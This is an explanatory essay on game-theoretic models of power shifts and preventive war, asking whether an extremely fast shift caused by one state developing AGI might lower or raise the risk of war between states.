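# Could an extremely fast shift in power lower the risk of war?

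## Why rapid power shifts are expected to cause war, and three reasons they might not

In international relations, a power shift is a change in two states' chances of winning a war against each other. One state rises and the other declines. Scholars have long thought such shifts dangerous because the declining state may prefer to attack while its odds are still good. A preventive war is an attack made to avoid facing a stronger opponent later, and the term covers limited strikes as well as invasions.

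Since the 1990s, game theorists have modelled how large, rapid shifts in power can cause war. The familiar historical shifts took years or decades, as when an economy industrialised or an army rearmed. Advanced AI could bring a much faster one. If one state built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, well before its rivals did, the military balance might change within months. The theory seems to imply that a shift this fast would carry the greatest risk of war, but that conclusion may not apply if the shift is over before anyone could fight about it.

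### Why there is usually a deal to be had

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, based his account of war on the fact that war is expensive and both sides know this beforehand. Suppose two people have to divide 100 dollars, and either of them can fight instead of bargaining. A fight costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 30 dollars to each (half of 100, less 20). Both do better under any split from 31–69 to 69–31, because a deal saves the 40 dollars that a fight would waste.

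The same reasoning applies to two states, A and B. A's chance of winning a war is p, and the costs of war to each state, as a share of the prize, are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. A will refuse any peaceful share smaller than p − c<sub>A</sub>, since it can expect that much from fighting. B will refuse to leave A with more than p + c<sub>B</sub>. Both states prefer any division between those two points to war, and these divisions form the bargaining range.

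Fearon assumed that the states do not like gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that a range exists even without those assumptions. Two states that both want an indivisible city could avoid war by drawing lots for it, with the same odds they would have had in the war. Slantchev (2014), in his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, points out that the range exists even when one state is sure to lose, because that state can still inflict losses on the winner, which gives the winner a reason to leave it something.

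If a deal better than war always exists, it is odd that wars happen. One explanation is that states bluff and hide their real strength, so they misjudge what the other side would accept. Power shifts are another explanation, which doesn't depend on bluffing or mistakes.

### Why a shift that both sides foresee can still end in war

Let A now be the declining state and B the rising one, and suppose both know exactly what is coming. The prize yields a benefit worth 1 in every period (a year, say). A wins a war with chance p if it fights now and with the lower chance q if it fights later. A war permanently decides who gets the prize. The costs of war, c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, are measured per period, like the prize. A discount factor d measures patience. At d = 0.9, a benefit next year is worth nine-tenths of the same benefit this year, and the present year makes up a tenth of the total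 value of holding the prize forever.

If A fights now, it can expect p − c<sub>A</sub> per period. If it keeps the peace, the best B can do for it this year is to hand over the entire prize, worth 1. From next year on B will be stronger. It could then get 1 − q − c<sub>B</sub> by fighting and will never settle for less, which leaves A with q + c<sub>B</sub> at most. So A prefers war whenever

$$p - c_A > (1-d) + d\,(q + c_B).$$

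The left side is the value of war now, and the right side is the value of the most generous peace that A can believe in. Powell's general condition for a breakdown of bargaining reduces to this one when both parties count their costs per period.

If d = 0.9, p = 0.7 and each side's cost of war is 0.1, war now is worth 0.6 to the declining state. Peace is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9(q + 0.1) = 0.19 + 0.9q, so war follows if q will be below about 0.46.

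War is a puzzle here because both sides would still prefer a deal. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is going to drop from 0.7 to 0.4. Giving A a steady share of 0.7 every year from now on would be better than war for both sides, since A would get 0.7 instead of 0.6 and B would get 0.3 instead of 0.2. But once B has grown strong, it can expect 0.5 from fighting and will no longer accept 0.3. A knows that B would then break the agreement, and there is no court or police force to enforce it. This is the commitment problem: the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails.

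A can also have a motive for war without expecting B to attack it later. In Fearon's account, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown. Reassuring A that B has no aggressive plans doesn't remove this motive, because B could still use its greater strength to get better terms year after year.

The inequality also favors peace by assuming that the declining state gets everything the rising state would be willing to give up. In Fearon's own model, the rising state makes all the demands and leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting. With the same numbers, war then follows if q will fall below about 0.66, instead of 0.46. As the two states become very patient, any foreseen decline is enough to cause war.

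A faster shift leaves B less time to compensate A. If A's fall from 0.7 to 0.4 came in three yearly steps, B could hand over the whole prize for all three years, and peace would be worth about 0.64 to A, a little more than war. If the fall comes in a single year, B can offer only that year's prize, and peace is worth 0.55. If it comes in a month, B has almost nothing to offer. In the limit, war follows when the drop is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, or p − q > c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. Shortening a shift therefore makes war more likely in this model, and never less likely.

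How often this happens outside the model is less clear. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could not have bound itself to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany's leaders more willing to take risks in a crisis that also had other causes, but he does not claim that it caused the war by itself. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell concedes that the condition seems to require a very large shift, and he leaves open how much it matters in the real world. Some people expect AI to cause a shift of that size.

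### What the calculation takes for granted

In this model, the declining state, A, foresees the shift and knows the exact value of q. It also moves first and can choose war in the opening period, while the old odds still hold.

A state may not see a shift coming, because its rival may build up in secret. A separate group of models deals with hidden build-ups. Even a state that sees everything may be unable to act if the change arrives before its armed forces can. In that case the model has no opening period, and the game starts after the shift. The odds are then settled at q, nobody expects them to change again, and the ordinary bargaining range returns. The argument that speed could lower the risk of war starts from this gap in the standard model.

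### Three reasons a very fast shift might be safer

*The declining state may run out of time.* Its reaction time is the time it needs to recognize the shift, decide what to do and carry out the decision. The strongest version of the claim is that a shift shorter than this reaction time cannot cause a preventive war, even if the declining state would have wanted one. For example, a government that needs a year to notice a shift, agree to attack and mount the attack cannot stop a shift that is complete four months after its first sign.

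A state could be slow to recognize a power shift driven by AI, to decide how to respond, and to act. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum essay, suggests that the moment when AI becomes decisive will probably be clear only in hindsight. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a newly developed AGI. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, and the more aggressive responses would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

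That last essay comes close to making the claim itself. It criticizes a proposal that rival states should deter one another from building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) by threatening to attack each other's projects. One of its objections is that a side able to reach superintelligence before being hit could then block the attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a gradual AI lead would show rivals the result of the race in advance and give them time to intervene, so a decisive lead would probably have to come from a very rapid leap. Neither work concludes that such a leap would make war less likely. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI. If they do, getting through that period quickly might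 be safer, but for a reason other than reaction time. The claim that a fast shift lowers the risk of war by leaving rivals too little time to react is therefore partly a reconstruction.

Katzke and Futerman in fact expect a serious risk of war, because they doubt that a state could hide a superintelligence project, given its energy use, buildings, supply chains and the movements of its researchers. A rival can act as soon as it has good grounds to expect the shift, which may be long before the shift begins. If everyone sees a three-month leap coming three years ahead, the declining state has three years to respond. A rival that expects a leap without knowing its date may even strike earlier because of that uncertainty. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* draws this conclusion from the difficulty of spotting the decisive moment.

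*A completed shift may leave nothing to fight over.* No supporter of this claim has set it out in print, so it has to be reconstructed almost entirely, using Fearon's model. In that model, once the shift has happened, the rising state demands the most its rival will concede without a fight, and the rival concedes it. All the danger of war comes before then, because a preventive war can't prevent a loss that has already happened. In its strongest form, the claim is that a very fast shift amounts to a fait accompli, a change completed before the other side can respond, and that a rational loser will accept the result because a war to reverse it would have to be fought at the new, worse odds.

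This argument holds up well within the model, provided the shift is finished. If the declining state expects to slide further, for instance from 0.4 to 0.2, it faces the same calculation again, now starting from 0.4. The argument also covers only the commitment problem. Two states can still misjudge each other after a shift, and a sudden one gives them little experience of the new balance to judge by.

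*Overwhelming advantage may deter.* A state that expects almost certain defeat has little reason to start a war. Slantchev's certain loser would give up the entire prize rather than fight, since it would suffer the damage of war and still lose the prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The step from superiority to peace relies on an older idea, which Fearon takes from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In the 100-dollar example, if each side is sure it would win, each values the fight at 80 dollars and no split can satisfy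 both. A lead too large for anyone to misread should remove that kind of disagreement. The strongest form of the claim is that a big enough lead keeps the peace better than any balance of power would.

The first of two objections to this is that people do misread large leads. Slantchev retells the story of Melos, the small island that Athens ordered to submit during the Peloponnesian War. The Melians knew they were hopelessly outnumbered, but they counted on the gods and on help from Sparta, and refused. The Athenians took the city, killed the men and enslaved everyone else.

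The other objection is more serious, because it involves no misjudgment. A state may attack to prevent its rival from gaining an advantage that would deter it once it existed. If q = 0 in the inequality, the declining state expects to end up wholly at its rival's mercy. With the other numbers as before, the best peace is worth only 0.19, and the state will fight now if its present chance of winning is better than 0.29, so it may choose a war that it will probably lose. Fearon argues against Blainey that preventive war can break out between states that agree perfectly about their relative strength, and partly because they agree. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to superintelligence, arguing that nobody could hold a state with that kind of lead to its earlier agreements, so its rivals have an unusually strong reason to stop it in advance.

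Two of the three claims therefore depend largely on the one about reaction time. The claims that a finished shift removes the motive for war and that a huge lead deters are both about the world after the shift. Before the shift, neither gives the declining state a reason to feel safer, and the prospect of total inferiority makes its position worse. They can lower the overall risk of war only if the declining state has no chance to act first. It will also not fight, whatever it expects, if its cost of acting, c<sub>A</sub>, is larger than p, as it would be for a war that ended in a full nuclear exchange. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival might judge a limited attack containable, whether it used cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear ones.

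### Why this matters for forecasts of AI rivalry

The rate at which past power shifts ended in war may be a poor guide to the risk of war over AI, because most of those shifts were slow. The declining states had years to notice, argue and prepare, and the rising states had years to buy them off. A rate taken from such cases could be too high for a shift that takes months, if rivals would have no time to act. It could as easily be too low, because a fast shift leaves little time for compensation and the mere expectation of one may set off an early attack. In a passage from *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* quoted by the newsletter Import AI, Burdette and Demelash count the expectation of rapid change and lasting first-mover advantages among the things that make a preventive attack more likely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*,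 observe that writers on the subject differ dramatically over how likely preventive conflict is, and they place Burdette and his colleagues at the low end. Part of the disagreement is about how large an advantage AGI would bring. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* includes the argument that AGI's first-mover advantages in war are smaller than people suppose, which would leave little reason for a preventive attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage is already driving the race and its dangers, whether or not the advantage ever arrives.

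## Models in which the declining state may not notice the shift in time

In the standard model, the declining state knows that power will shift and can act before it does. Some models written with AI in mind also assume that the declining state can act in time. In Patell and Guest's signalling game, the leading state tries to convince its rival that it would not abuse a decisive advantage, and the rival chooses between peace and preventive conflict before the advantage arrives, so the game cannot show whether a shift might come too quickly for the rival to respond. The models closest to that question grew out of research on secret weapons programmes, where a government has to decide whether to attack without knowing whether a programme exists.

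### A game of hidden investment

Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Known Unknowns*, analyse a two-period game. First, the rising state secretly decides whether to pay for a military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme, that will make it stronger in the second period. If it invests, the declining state gets a clear signal of this with probability s. If it does not invest, there is never a signal, so a declining state that sees nothing cannot be sure whether its rival has invested. The declining state then either attacks, which stops the weapons from arriving, or offers its rival a share of whatever they dispute. In the second period the two bargain again, with the weapons in place if the rising state invested and was not attacked.

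The outcome depends on s and three other quantities. The effect of the weapons, E, is the extra amount the declining state would have to concede once its rival had them, discounted because it lies in the future. The cost of preventive war, C, is the value that fighting would destroy. The declining state bears all of this loss because it makes the offers and in peacetime gives its rival only what the rival could get by fighting. K is the price of the investment.

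When s = 1, the declining state sees every investment, so the game always ends in peace. If E is smaller than C, the weapons are not worth a war, and the declining state tolerates them. If E is larger than C, the declining state would attack as soon as it saw the investment. The rising state knows this and doesn't invest, because it would spend K and get nothing in return.

Fearon's model leads to a darker conclusion because power shifts on its own and the rising state cannot stop it. In Debs and Monteiro's game, the rising state chooses whether to invest in the shift, and the threat of attack can deter it if the investment is visible. This works only if K, the net cost of investing, is above zero. If the technology earned more than it cost, the rising state would invest even when it expected an attack, and visibility would only help its rival see what to attack. This could matter for AI,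 which companies build to sell.

### Attacking on suspicion

When the signal is unreliable, neither state can do well by acting predictably. If the declining state attacked only after a clear signal, a rival with a good chance of escaping notice would always invest. But if the rival always invested, the declining state would always attack, and investing would be pointless. Game Theory 101's *Covert Nuclear Programs* introduces this kind of problem with football penalties, where a goalkeeper would learn to anticipate a kicker who always shot to the left.

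Suppose E is larger than C, so that the weapons are worth a war to the declining state. Peace still holds if the rival's expected gain from a hidden investment, (1 − s)E, is no larger than K. If the gain is larger, both sides have to randomise. The rising state invests with probability b, and after silence the declining state holds back with probability r:

$$b = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)\,E/C}, \qquad r = \frac{K}{(1-s)\,E}.$$

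Each formula makes the other side indifferent between its options. An investment pays off only if the declining state misses it and holds back, so r makes the expected gain, r(1 − s)E, equal to the price K. Attacking loses the declining state C but saves it E if the rival has invested. The declining state is therefore indifferent when it believes the chance of a hidden investment is C/E, and b is the rate of investing that produces this belief when it has detected no investment.

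If E = 0.4, C = 0.2 and K = 0.05, peace holds as long as s is at least 0.875, because a hidden investment would then gain the rival at most 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05, which is what it costs. At s = 0.8, the rival invests with probability 0.83. The declining state gets a clear signal and attacks in two-thirds of plays. In the remaining third, it sees no signal but still attacks 37.5 percent of the time. The total chance of war is 0.79.

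| Chance of a clear signal (s) | Chance that the rival invests (b) | Chance of restraint after silence (r) | Chance of war | Share of wars against a rival that had not invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.625 | 0.79 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 44% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 50% |

The chance of war jumps from zero to 0.78 just below s = 0.875. As s falls further, the chance rises only slowly, but a larger share of the wars are against a rival that had built nothing, reaching half when there is no information at all.

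When s is below the threshold, becoming harder to watch doesn't help the rising state either. As signals become rarer, the declining state attacks more often without one, which exactly cancels the advantage of being hidden. An investment therefore succeeds with probability (1 − s)r = K/E, or one in eight, for every s in this range.

The chances of war in the table are surely too high to take literally. One reason is that in this game the rising state loses only its investment if it is attacked, since peace gives it no more than war would. If peace were worth 0.1 more to it than war, it would have more to lose from being caught, and a signal with s = 0.7 would be enough to keep the peace. Debs and Monteiro also study an endlessly repeated version, in which the declining state can offer generous terms to a rival that stays unarmed. This sometimes works, but generous terms also make preventive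 war more attractive, because a war would end the need for concessions, and the arrangement can fail even between very patient states.

### What speed does to the chance of a signal

None of these formulas includes speed. One could add it by reading s as the chance that the declining state notices the build-up early enough for a strike to stop it, though this goes beyond what Debs and Monteiro argue. Satellites, informants and defectors have less time to expose a three-month programme than a five-year one, so on this reading compressing a shift would lower s.

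On this reading, a faster shift makes war more likely. In the example, a build-up slow enough to have a 90 percent chance of being detected in time doesn't lead to war, but one fast enough to halve that chance makes war very likely. The declining state can attack because it fears a shift it hasn't detected, so lacking the time to recognize the shift, as the claim about reaction time supposes, doesn't prevent it from attacking.

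A chapter written with Muhammet Bas in Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012) models a more realistic build-up and reaches a similar result. A weapons programme has to pass through two stages, each partly by luck, and in every period the watching state either learns which stage the programme has reached or learns nothing. If a programme known to be in its second stage would be worth a war, the watching state attacks when it learns that the second stage has begun. It may also attack after too long without news, because its suspicion grows with every period in which it learns nothing. If the programme has a 30 percent chance per period of passing the first stage and a 10 percent chance of passing the second, then by their formula the chance that it has already reached the second stage is 28 percent after one period without news, 60 percent after three and 94 percent after ten.

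Coe and Bas conclude that a rival who is expected to master the technology quickly arouses more suspicion. The state watching it becomes willing to attack on weaker evidence, so both war and mistaken war become more likely. A technically stronger rival is therefore less likely to end up with the weapons. In the published version, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) point out that policies that slow a nuclear programme may therefore encourage proliferation.

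In their model, a lucky programme can still pass both stages in one period, before the watcher is worried enough to act. Bas and Coe also prove that suspicion doesn't always climb towards certainty. This happens when the second stage is easier than the first. If the chance of passing in each period is 30 percent for the first stage and 50 percent for the second, for example, the watcher's estimate of the chance that the rival has passed only the first stage never rises above 43 percent, because a rival who had got that far would probably have finished by now. A shift that starts slowly and ends very quickly can therefore attract less suspicion than one that ends slowly, although each period of waiting is also more dangerous.

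### When the intelligence can be wrong in both directions

In Debs and Monteiro's game, signals are sometimes missing but never false. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) allows both false alarms and missed bombs. A weak state secretly chooses whether to build a bomb. If it has not built one, it can prove this by opening its facilities to inspectors, but some governments would lose so much face by doing so that they would rather be attacked. A strong state's intelligence service then reports "bomb" or "no bomb", and each report is correct with the same known probability. The strong state wants to avoid attacking a rival that has no bomb, but it wants even more to avoid leaving a rival with one.

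When the weak state badly wants the bomb, poor intelligence makes the strong state less cautious. A weak state that expects to escape notice is more likely to build, and the strong state knows this. Below a certain level of accuracy, the strong state attacks whenever the report is "bomb" and sometimes when it is "no bomb". Above that level, it never attacks after "no bomb" and may hold back even after "bomb", because it expects a well-watched rival not to build and suspects the report is wrong.

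In the numerical example of Jelnov and colleagues, reports are correct 80 percent of the time and the overall chance of an attack is 73 percent. Even when the weak state has built nothing, refuses inspection and is correctly reported to have no bomb, the strong state attacks 37.5 percent of the time. They liken this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By their formula, the switch to cautious behaviour comes at an accuracy of about 0.86, although they print 0.818. At an accuracy of 0.9, the chance of an attack is only about 18 percent by the same formulas.

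The weak state gains from this caution too. Jelnov and colleagues observe that it would benefit from leaking information that helps its enemy see it more clearly. In *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption*, Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) give the weak state a technology for disrupting the strong state's intelligence. They find that a better version leaves the weak state worse off, because the strong state allows for possible disruption and attacks more readily. The weak state would be better off giving up the technology if it could do so credibly. If speed hides a build-up in much the same way, a state planning a rapid build-up would face the same problem, because its rival would allow for that possibility in advance.

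These results depend on what the strong state wants. Jelnov and colleagues contrast their model with one by Baliga and Sjöström, in which the strong state can be an opportunist that wants to attack only if its rival does not have the weapons. An opportunist holds back when in doubt, so ambiguity protects the weak state. This matters for very fast shifts because a strong state that suspects the shift is still under way has a reason to attack, whereas one that suspects it is already complete may be too afraid to. A shorter shift leaves less time in which the strong state could be right that it is still under way.

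### What would let a fast shift pass in peace

*The declining state doubts that the shift is possible.* Debs and Monteiro assume both sides know that the rising state is able to invest. Suppose instead that the declining state thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that the rising state is able to. In the worked example, a declining state that sees no signal attacks only if it puts the chance of a hidden investment above C/E, which is one half. Its estimate can't rise that high when it sees no signal, so it never attacks without a clear one. A rising state that is able to invest then does so whenever s is below 0.875, and war breaks out only if the declining state detects the investment. The chance of war is then 0.3 × s.

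This reverses the earlier result. The risk of war is zero when s is 0.9, jumps to 24 percent at s = 0.8, and then falls as the shift gets faster, to 6 percent at s = 0.2 and to zero when timely detection is impossible. Moderately fast shifts are the most dangerous in this case. Extremely fast ones are almost as safe as fully visible ones, although they leave the declining state facing a stronger rival.

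How low the declining state's suspicion must be to prevent war depends on the stakes. In the example, anything below 50 percent is low enough. If the weapons had an effect of 0.8 and a war cost only 0.1, the limit would be 12.5 percent. So when a shift threatens to leave the declining state at its rival's mercy, peace depends on that state hardly believing in the shift. Open predictions of the shift make such disbelief less likely.

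*The declining state has no strike ready.* All these games assume that an attack takes no time to prepare, so none of them contradicts the simplest form of the claim about reaction time, that the shift is over before the declining state could mount a strike. But a government that worries about a sudden shift can prepare in advance. It can choose targets, plant malicious code in the other side's networks and settle who may order an attack. It then needs only the time to carry out the decision. For speed to keep the peace, the shift would have to come before the government had made these preparations, which again requires that it did not take the danger seriously.

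*War costs more than the shift.* If C is at least as large as E, the declining state accepts the shift whether it notices it or not. In the example, C would have to double, from 0.2 to 0.4. Speed does not lower the risk of war in this case, because the declining state would accept a slow shift too. Like a high cost of war, a short delay to the rising state's plans makes a strike less worthwhile. In Debs and Monteiro's repeated game, an attack stops the rising state from investing for a limited number of periods. With a discount factor of 0.9, a strike that prevents investment for four further periods is worthwhile against a shift about a quarter as large as the one needed to justify a strike with no lasting effect. If the rising state could rebuild within weeks, the declining state would have much less reason to attack.

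### Doubt about the reason for a delay

*The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong 2023) models how disbelief in a power shift can protect against war in a different setting, stalled talks between two states. One state may be stalling on purpose to buy time while it arms or finds allies, or the delay may have an innocent cause, such as illness, bad communications or trouble at home. The other state can wait or attack. It would rather attack if its rival is growing stronger and keep talking if not, but it can't tell which is true.

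Suppose, as in Dong's illustrative example, that an accident delays the talks 45 percent of the time, and that growing stronger would raise the rival's payoff from war from 0.35 to 0.8. If the declining state can see the cause of each delay and puts the chance that its rival is rising below 44 percent, there is no war. A rising rival doesn't dare to stall, so it grows stronger only if an accident delays the talks.

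When the cause of a delay is hidden, the outcome depends on how suspicious the other state was initially. If it puts the chance that its rival is rising below about 26 percent, it waits, and a rising rival can always stall until its rise is complete without a fight. Between 26 and 44 percent, uncertainty leads it to attack after any delay, including innocent ones, because it knows that a rising rival would make excuses for stalling. Above 44 percent, it attacks whether or not it can see the cause. The published version, *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiations* (Dong 2025), concludes that doubt lowers the risk of war under some conditions and raises it under others. Below 26 percent in this example, there was no war for doubt to prevent, but doubt raises the chance that a large shift happens peacefully.

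Dong also lets the rise take an uncertain number of periods. Suppose a rising rival has a 30 percent chance of completing its rise in each period. Each delay without a visible change then multiplies the odds that the rival is rising by 0.7/0.45, or about 1.6, so an initial suspicion of 10 percent grows to 50 percent after five delays. The other state attacks once its suspicion passes a certain level, so a rise that needs only one or two delays may finish before then, while one that needs many probably won't. If a rise usually took a single period, each uneventful delay would lower the other state's suspicion, because a rising rival would already have finished. Of these models, this one best supports the claim about reaction time, though Dong adds that the other state waits less time when the expected shift is larger or more likely to succeed.

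Dong illustrates the two outcomes with two cases involving Japan. In 1903 Russia kept putting off talks over Manchuria, citing bureaucratic procedure, illness in the royal family and the Emperor's holidays. After months of this, Japan decided that Russia was using the time to strengthen its forces in the region, and went to war in 1904. In 1915 China dragged out talks over Japan's Twenty-One Demands, which would have given Japan control over much of the Chinese government. China's foreign minister pleaded poor health and had his staff serve tea and cigarettes while Chinese diplomats sought help abroad. Japan suspected nothing. By May, Britain and the United States opposed the demands, and Japan had to drop the most objectionable ones. The 1915 case is weaker evidence about military shifts than it looks, because China gained diplomatic backing rather than a new ability to win a war.

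## Models that compare slow shifts with fast ones

Several models assume that the declining state can see its rival's whole rise. They can be used to compare a shift that takes decades directly with one that takes months. Their results differ on which is more dangerous, largely because their assumptions differ about who gets to move first.

### Concessions for slow shifts, war for fast ones

The best-known comparison is a model in Powell's 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) restates it. Two states divide a territory, and in every period the declining state either attacks or proposes a new division. The rising state's chance of winning a war increases by the same amount each period for a known number of periods, then stays constant.

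If power shifts in small enough steps, the declining state makes a series of small concessions, because it loses less by each one than it would by going to war. If a step is larger than the two states' combined costs of war, and both are patient enough, war is certain, for the same reason as in the commitment inequality. With the same numbers as before (a discount factor of 0.9, a starting chance of 0.7 and a cost of war of 0.1 for each side), war is certain if the declining state's chance of winning falls by more than about 0.24 in one period.

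Powell doubted that real shifts are large enough for this, but he was considering differences in economic growth. His doubt is therefore less reassuring about a shift that comes from a new technology.

A slow shift in power may also help a declining state that is unsure how much its rival wants. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, had Britain in the 1930s in mind. A declining state would rather appease a rival with limited aims and fight one with unlimited aims, and if it must fight, it would rather do so early. A slow shift gives it time to make a small concession and see what the rival demands next, whereas a shift within months forces it to choose before it has learned much.

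### How long a period lasts

Powell's rule is about the size of the shift per period, but the model doesn't specify how long a period is. One can think of a period as the time between the declining state's chances to change course. A four-month shift would then take one period for a government that reconsiders its policy once a year, and four periods for a government that does so every month.

The alert government also fights, even though it looks safer by Powell's rule because the fall from 0.7 to 0.4 comes in four monthly steps of only 0.075 each. The rule identifies only steps that are certain to cause war, and a series of smaller steps can cause war too. What the rising state can offer depends on how much time passes, however often the government meets, and four months of the entire prize are worth little compared with a permanent loss. With patience still at 0.9 per year, peace is worth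 about 0.52 to the declining state and war 0.6.

Slow decision-making by a government doesn't necessarily make war less likely either. In Powell's model, the declining state always has one move before power shifts, and if the whole shift happens between that move and the next, there is the least time for compensation. Slow decision-making prevents war only if the government has no chance to decide between the time it could first foresee the shift and the shift itself.

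### Slow shifts that add up

Krainin (2017), whom Dong cites, showed that even fairly slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they last long enough. In Krainin's model, the war sometimes comes only after a delay.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning starts at 0.7 and falls by 0.1 a year, far less than 0.24. If the decline stops at 0.3, the rising state can just barely keep the peace by handing over the whole prize for the four years of decline. If the decline continues to 0.2, even handing over the whole prize for five years isn't enough. Those five years, followed by a share of 0.3, are worth 0.59 to the declining state, slightly less than the 0.6 it expects from fighting now.

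A state may delay war if its decline is slow at first and fast later. It does better to enjoy the peace during the slow years and attack just before the fast decline begins.

Krainin's result means that a slow rise can still cause war if it goes far enough, not that fast shifts are safer. If the fall from 0.7 to 0.2 came in a single year, peace would be worth only 0.37.

### When the rising state pays for every step

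*Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) changes two features of Powell's model. The rising state has to pay to arm in each round, and its new strength takes effect before the declining state can respond. After each round, the declining state either attacks or proposes a division. The rising state can keep arming until it is sure to win a war.

In this model the cost of arming can cause a war. Fighting would settle the dispute for good, and the rising state could then spend its money on something else. To keep it at peace, the declining state has to make up for that lost opportunity in every round still to come. If enough rounds remain, these payments add up to more than a war would cost. Let k be the price of one round of arming, d the discount factor, and N the number of rounds still ahead. The set-up then implies that the declining state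 prefers war to a string of concessions when

$$k\,d\,(1-d^{N}) > c_A + c_B.$$

The size of each step doesn't appear in this condition. Suppose the declining state starts with a 0.7 chance of winning, and each round of arming lowers that chance by 0.05 and costs the rising state 0.3. The whole rise takes 14 rounds. After the first round, 13 remain, which is just enough to cause war. With 12 remaining, the declining state would make concessions instead. In this example, the mechanism works only if a round of arming costs more than a fifth of what the disputed prize yields in a period, so it applies only to very expensive rivalries.

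The same threat of war can also support what Frendem and his co-authors call a grand bargain. The declining state makes a generous offer and repeats it as long as the rising state doesn't arm. If the rising state arms, the declining state attacks. Both can gain because they avoid the costs of war and arming. In the example, the declining state could keep any share from 0.60 to 0.78 of the prize. War remains possible under the same conditions, and the model cannot predict which outcome will occur.

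Frendem and colleagues illustrate the bargain with the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia. Britain made limited concessions in 1873, 1885 and 1895. Russia then began to extend its railways towards the Afghan border, and British officials expected that it could soon move a huge army there. In 1907 Britain agreed to a single settlement covering Afghanistan, Tibet and Iran, an area of about 3.5 million square kilometres. The case is an imperfect test because Russia had just lost a war against Japan. Frendem and colleagues reply that British officials still saw Russia as a serious threat in the region, but the defeat may also have made Russia easier to deal with.

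Suppose the rising state can go from its present position to certain victory in one round. After that round, the declining state has no more arming to pay for, so the cause of war in long transitions is absent. There is also no way to enforce a grand bargain. Frendem and colleagues point out that if the rising state could arm only once, its rival would have no reason to carry out the threat of war afterwards, because power would already have shifted. The rising state therefore arms, and the declining state concedes. In this model a one-step shift is peaceful no matter how large it is, although the declining state loses almost everything.

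This peace holds only if the declining state cannot act before the arming takes effect. If it could act once, it would face the earlier choice between a war worth 0.6 and a peace worth 0.19, and it would attack. The shift must also be complete after one step. It would not be complete if each new generation of AI systems added to a state's lead, even if the generations were only months apart.

The grand bargain also offers little protection when power shifts without a decision to arm, for instance through economic growth. In the example, it can survive such shifts only up to a total of 0.18. A larger shift would force the two states to renegotiate, and Frendem and colleagues found no way to sustain any bargain when a large shift of this kind happened quickly.

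### A race between the shift and the attack

*Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith 2021) comes closest to formalizing the claim about reaction time. In its model, two states try to form an alliance against a third, the target. In each period the attempt succeeds with probability r, so a higher r means a faster shift. If the attempt fails, the two states offer the target a settlement for that period, and the target either accepts or attacks to block the alliance. If it succeeds, the target can no longer prevent the shift in power.

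If the shift is small or slow enough, the allies can keep the target from attacking by offering concessions. Benson and Smith give German unification within NATO in 1990 as an example. If the shift is both large and fast, even conceding the whole prize isn't enough. The target then attacks when the first attempt fails, so the chance of war is 1 − r, where r is the chance that the first attempt succeeds.

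Suppose the alliance would lower the value of war to the target from 0.6 to 0.3, a fall of the same size as the earlier example's, from 0.7 to 0.4. Concessions then keep the peace as long as r is at most about 0.15. The last column of the table shows a variation on their model where the target can attack once before the first attempt.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (r) | Average number of periods needed | Chance of war | Chance of war if the target can move first |
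|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

In the original model, war is most likely when a shift is just too fast for concessions to work, and the chance of war falls towards zero as the shift gets faster. Benson and Smith conclude that the conditions that make preventive war most attractive also make it unlikely. But this result depends on the target being unable to act before the first attempt. If it gets one chance to do so, it attacks for certain whenever the shift is too fast for concessions to work, because their inequality also describes its choice at that point.

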